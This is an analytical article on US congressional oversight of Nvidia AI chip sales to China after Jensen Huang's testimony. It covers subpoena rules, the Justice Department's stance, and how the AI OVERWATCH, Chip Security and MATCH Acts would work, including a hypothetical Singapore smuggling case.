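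House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, because each newly elected House is legally a new body. For this reason, the committee seeking Trump's records from Mazars had to reissue its subpoena in February 2021. A subpoena from Brian Mast, the current chairman, would therefore lapse in less than four weeks, and a witness could delay until then. The transcripts and documents the committees already have will remain available to their successors. Senate subpoenas generally survive, because only about a third of senators face election every two years and the Senate treats itself as a continuing body.

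The Select Committee on China will lapse too unless the new House renews it. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65 and renewed it two years later. Its popularity with both parties makes another renewal likely, and Ro Khanna, as its senior Democrat, would be an obvious candidate to lead it. If the House lets it lapse, the Foreign Affairs Committee can continue the inquiry because it has authority over export controls. But the inquiry would lose a staff that has studied Nvidia's sales since April 2025.

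Democrats will also gain power over spending. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is in line to lead the Senate subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, said he was prepared to withhold its money. This may worry Lutnick more than contempt, because Congress can withhold money without the Justice Department. But the Commerce Department also enforces the export controls, so a broad cut could leave fewer people looking for smugglers.

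### The Justice Department's position

A Justice Department official said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on television three days later, but said the department would charge anyone at Nvidia, including the chief executive, if it learned that they had committed a crime (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

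How much weight "no evidence" deserves depends on how thoroughly the department looked. Three people told Reuters that the department had conducted no formal investigation of Huang before Trump defended him, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). When a reporter asked Blanche on November 24 whether there had been one, he replied, "For what?" He then nodded when asked whether he had assured Trump that Huang would not be indicted, as Gooding reported in *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*. If prosecutors had been investigating other people, Blanche could truthfully say that they had found nothing against Huang, but that would be a much weaker claim than Trump's, which was that a thorough investigation had exonerated Huang.

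The department is investigating Nvidia's customers. In the weeks before December 2, it served Nvidia with subpoenas, reportedly for information about Megaspeed and the diversion of servers made by Supermicro. Sources told ABC News that Nvidia was a witness and not the subject of the investigation (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). Prosecutors call someone a "subject" if their conduct is within the scope of the inquiry, and a "target" if prosecutors have substantial evidence against them and are likely to charge them. A witness can become either if the evidence changes.

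Meeks's account is compatible with these reports, though his wording was too broad. He told reporters that, by Huang's testimony, no one from Nvidia "was asked about anything", but the department had asked the company for information and Commerce investigators had requested its sales records in May 2025. Meeks was talking about the investigation that had supposedly cleared Huang, and investigators can subpoena company records without interviewing him or his staff about Alice Huang.

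Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on December 6 that the FBI had ongoing investigations involving Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Prosecutors may ask Congress to delay some interviews or keep documents private while those investigations continue. They can also obtain evidence that the committees can't easily get, by searching devices under a warrant or offering leniency to the brokers they have already charged. If one of those brokers says that somebody at Nvidia knew where the servers were going, Blanche will have to reconsider his assurance.

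## What export-control laws Congress could pass

Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen who questioned Jensen Huang on December 1, want Congress to pass new export-control laws by the end of 2026. Huang told them that chips can be diverted at too many points for Nvidia to see, which is a good argument for tracking them. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three measures to the annual defense authorization bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines China needs to make its own chips.

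### How the measures reached the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three as separate bills. It approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June the act's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the House's defense bill. The House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

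The Senate's bill became the main vehicle for the chip measures. In July its managers put all three into one package of amendments, according to a news item reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). They shortened the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on selling the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. Democrats, who opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, voted against starting debate. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the package was still only a proposal on November 12, the day Huang resigned.

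The scandal gave the measures new momentum. The last approval the negotiators needed was from Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. He gave it on December 3, shortly before opening Huang's public hearing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

House Republicans published the compromise text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on December 8. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two of its chip clauses. One would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The other would cap shipments of a class of chips to China at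 50% of the number shipped to U.S. customers. The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

Two other proposals matter less now. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but congressional leaders dropped it from last year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department clear power over foreign customers who use American chips over the internet. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has backed language with a similar aim in the AI OVERWATCH Act, so the separate bill is mainly a fallback.

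### How each measure would work

The Commerce Department would be the main enforcer of all three acts.

| Measure | Who must do what | What triggers it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH: sales | Commerce refuses licences for Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months | A licence application for a country of concern | Chipmakers, in lost sales |
| AI OVERWATCH: remote access | Cloud companies keep Chinese AI firms off restricted chips | A request to rent the chips | Cloud companies, in lost business and customer checks |
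| Chip Security | Exporters provide a way to check where chips are | An export, or a later transfer abroad | Exporters, plus a small Commerce staff |
| MATCH | Toolmakers limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | A sale to China, or a service call there | Toolmakers, in lost sales |

The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law the administration's current policy of keeping Blackwell chips out of China. The administration could still approve sales of less advanced chips such as the H200, but Congress would have 30 days to block a licence.

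Congress would struggle to use that power to block a sale the president supports. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a measure that goes to the president. A president who wants a sale would veto a measure to block it, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has a similar power over large arms sales and has never used it to block one. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

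The 30 days would at least let Congress object before chips left the country. The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), and the public learned the total only in November.

The Commerce Department set a similar limit by regulation in January 2026, so the 50% cap is less of a change than RIA Novosti's headline about tighter restrictions suggests. Putting the cap into law would stop the administration from relaxing it without Congress. If the law compares sales of the same class of chip, China's allowance will also shrink as American customers move to newer models.

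The Chip Security Act would take longer to have any effect. Huizenga's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the commerce secretary 210 days to study ways of detecting diversion and report to Congress. Proposed rules would follow within 270 days of enactment and final ones within a year. From then on, advanced AI chips going to or moving within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism".

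The secretary could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region or company. One is a regular audit at the buyer's site. Another is a signed statement that every chip is accounted for. The statement would come from an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or from another organisation the secretary considers reliable.

A third option is to check a chip's location by sending it a message from a trusted server and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, therefore takes at least about 26 milliseconds, while one to a chip in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, could take only a few. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied the secret key it uses to identify itself. A slow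 reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion could also cause the delay.

The secretary could also keep a register of each chip's location and user, and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. Breaking the rules would carry the existing penalties for export violations. But the amendment does not let the secretary require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside an approved area, or any physical change to hardware for location checks. The secretary could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness and national security, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

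The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more staff and $12 million through 2031. The office expects the bill's new mandates to cost companies less than $214 million a year. That figure largely excludes the potentially large cost of building and running the trackers, because the office does not count conditions on an export licence as new mandates.

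The MATCH Act is aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips itself. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The negotiators softened the servicing rule so that companies could service restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

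### A sale to a Singapore cloud company

Suppose a company registered in Singapore but secretly controlled by people in China orders 10,000 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Johor. The company plans to smuggle 2,000 of the chips to Shenzhen and rent out the other 8,000 to a Chinese AI developer.

A rule the administration issued on November 16 requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore and Malaysia, so the seller would have to apply for one. If the Commerce Department found out who controlled the buyer, it could refuse the licence, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would probably require it to. But the buyer is a Singapore company on paper, and none of the three acts would by itself reveal its real owners. Congress's 30-day review probably wouldn't help either, because it is aimed at sales to countries of concern and the application would name Singapore and Malaysia.

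Megaspeed's history shows what a licensing officer might notice. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company three weeks after the October 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers, and that Megaspeed became an Nvidia cloud partner four days later. It had no customers at that point and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. An officer reviewing its later orders would have had good reason to ask who was paying, but sellers shipped without licences because Megaspeed was also Singaporean on paper.

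Nvidia might sell the 10,000 chips to a manufacturer in the United States that builds them into servers and exports them. McGuire points out that US rules do not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States. He names Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, as a possible source of the chips Megaspeed received after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

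The Chip Security Act would not close this gap, because it does not cover chips while they are in the United States. It would apply when the manufacturer exported the servers, and would require the manufacturer to attach a security mechanism. The Commerce Department could then record the Singapore company as the user and check its name, even if Nvidia had never dealt with the company directly.

Smugglers now ship two thousand chips from Johor to Shenzhen in crates with false labels. The Chip Security Act would be most useful at this step, but how soon it worked would depend on the mechanism the secretary had chosen.

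With audits, the company could show inspectors all 10,000 chips and ship the 2,000 a week later. The next audit would reveal the loss, unless the company found an excuse to keep some crates closed. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, when they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming only needs to have the chips there that day.

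Location checks would work faster. In Shenzhen, the smuggled chips would respond too slowly to the Singapore server to pass the check. If the smugglers kept them offline, they would not respond at all, and it would be hard to explain why 2,000 chips in one data centre had stopped responding. A few dozen might pass as faulty or switched off, so small thefts from many buyers could continue.

The March version of the bill required companies to tell the government about chips whose location they could not confirm, but Huizenga's June version says only that the final rule "may include" such a requirement. Without it, the seller could notice that the chips were not responding and not report it. Even a prompt report would not stop anyone from using the chips, because the secretary could not require a kill switch. Investigators could pursue the company and block its next order, but recovering the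 2,000 chips would be up to the Chinese authorities.

The other 8,000 chips are rented out and never leave Johor, so an audit or location check would find nothing wrong. Only the rules on remote access apply. The November 16 rule already bars China from renting large quantities of chips it could not buy, and the AI OVERWATCH language would give that policy a firmer legal basis. To comply, the cloud company would have to find out who its customers were, but in this example it already knows and does not intend to tell anyone. A more careful Chinese developer could also split the work among several companies, each renting a modest number of chips.

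The MATCH Act would not affect any of these steps. The Chip Security Act would also come too late for the chips that Megaspeed bought. Even if Trump signed the bill this month, its tracking rules might not take effect until December 2027, and they would apply to chips exported or transferred after that. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment.

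### Objections and replies

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that corporate profits should not override national security.

Huang usually objects that restrictions push Chinese customers towards Huawei. That objection has limited force against an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, because Nvidia already can't sell those chips to China. Nvidia would lose the chance that Trump changes his mind and decides to allow them. The company has told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

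The MATCH Act partly answers the same objection. Huawei can take Nvidia's place only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips, and those factories still rely on foreign machines. But Huang's argument applies to machines as well, since cutting off ASML gives China more reason to develop its own. Supporters are betting that China will take much longer to master lithography machines, which print the circuits on silicon, than chip design. That is probably a good bet for the next few years, given how few companies in the world can build the most advanced machines.

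Nvidia has objected to tracking on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building back doors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Huizenga's version largely addresses this concern, since it rules out compulsory kill switches and anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Nvidia has also weakened any claim that tracking is impractical. On November 30, the day before Huang's interview, it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

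The law would still be necessary, though Nvidia could argue that its own software is enough. Nvidia can drop its voluntary policy whenever it likes, and the policy covers only some of its customers and none of its competitors' customers. Huang's vagueness about Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed is another reason not to rely on the policy.

The administration had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July. But in January, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act as an attempt to undermine the president. The more substantive form of this objection is that a president needs to be able to offer or withhold chips when bargaining with Beijing, and Congress would take that choice away.

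Supporters can reply that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade and that the president controls export licences only because Congress delegated that power. Trump himself said in November 2025 that the most advanced chips should stay in the United States. The ban would make that position binding for 18 months. A permanent ban would be harder to defend, because a chip that is dangerous to sell today may be ordinary in three years.

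Beijing has denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It announced sweeping controls on them in October 2025 and suspended the controls only after a truce with Washington. The MATCH Act seems more likely than the Blackwell ban to provoke retaliation, because it would take away machines that Chinese factories can buy now.

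### The calendar, and what happens if the bill fails

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Last year, leaders released the final text of the annual defense bill on December 7, the House passed it on December 10, the Senate passed it on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day. At a similar pace, this year's bill would reach him before Christmas.

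Forecasts have been fairly optimistic. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), an advocate for tighter AI rules gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. That article appeared the day Scott gave his approval, and the odds have presumably improved since House Republicans published a text that includes the sales ban. McGuire thought two days later that Congress would probably pass all three by the end of the year.

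Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. Trump does have strong reasons to sign, but in December 2020 he vetoed a defense bill over the legal protections of social media companies and the renaming of military bases. Congress overrode that veto on January 1, 2021.

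This time, Congress could lose its chance to override a veto if it sent the bill to the president late. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If this one reached him after about December 22, he could leave it unsigned until the session ended, and it would fail without a veto that Congress could override. House and Senate leaders who want to keep the chip measures therefore have good reason to finish well before Christmas.

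If the defense bill failed or lost the chip measures, Congress could still vote on them separately. The House could do this in an afternoon under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that the Chip Security Act would get one. The Senate would be harder, because it can pass a bill quickly only if no senator objects, and a single senator friendly to Nvidia or the White House could force days of debate. Leaders could also attach the measures to a spending bill, which Trump would find nearly as hard to veto as the defense bill.

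Supporters would have to reintroduce the bills after January 3. Passing them should be easier than it was this year, because Democrats will be in control and Warren, who backs all three measures, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee. But Trump could veto a standalone chip bill without putting military spending at risk, so supporters might have to wait for the next defense bill, in late 2027.

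The Commerce Department could do much of this without Congress, for instance by making location checks a condition of every export licence for Singapore or Malaysia. It could act faster than the Chip Security Act requires, but Howard Lutnick or a later commerce secretary could undo the rules just as quickly.
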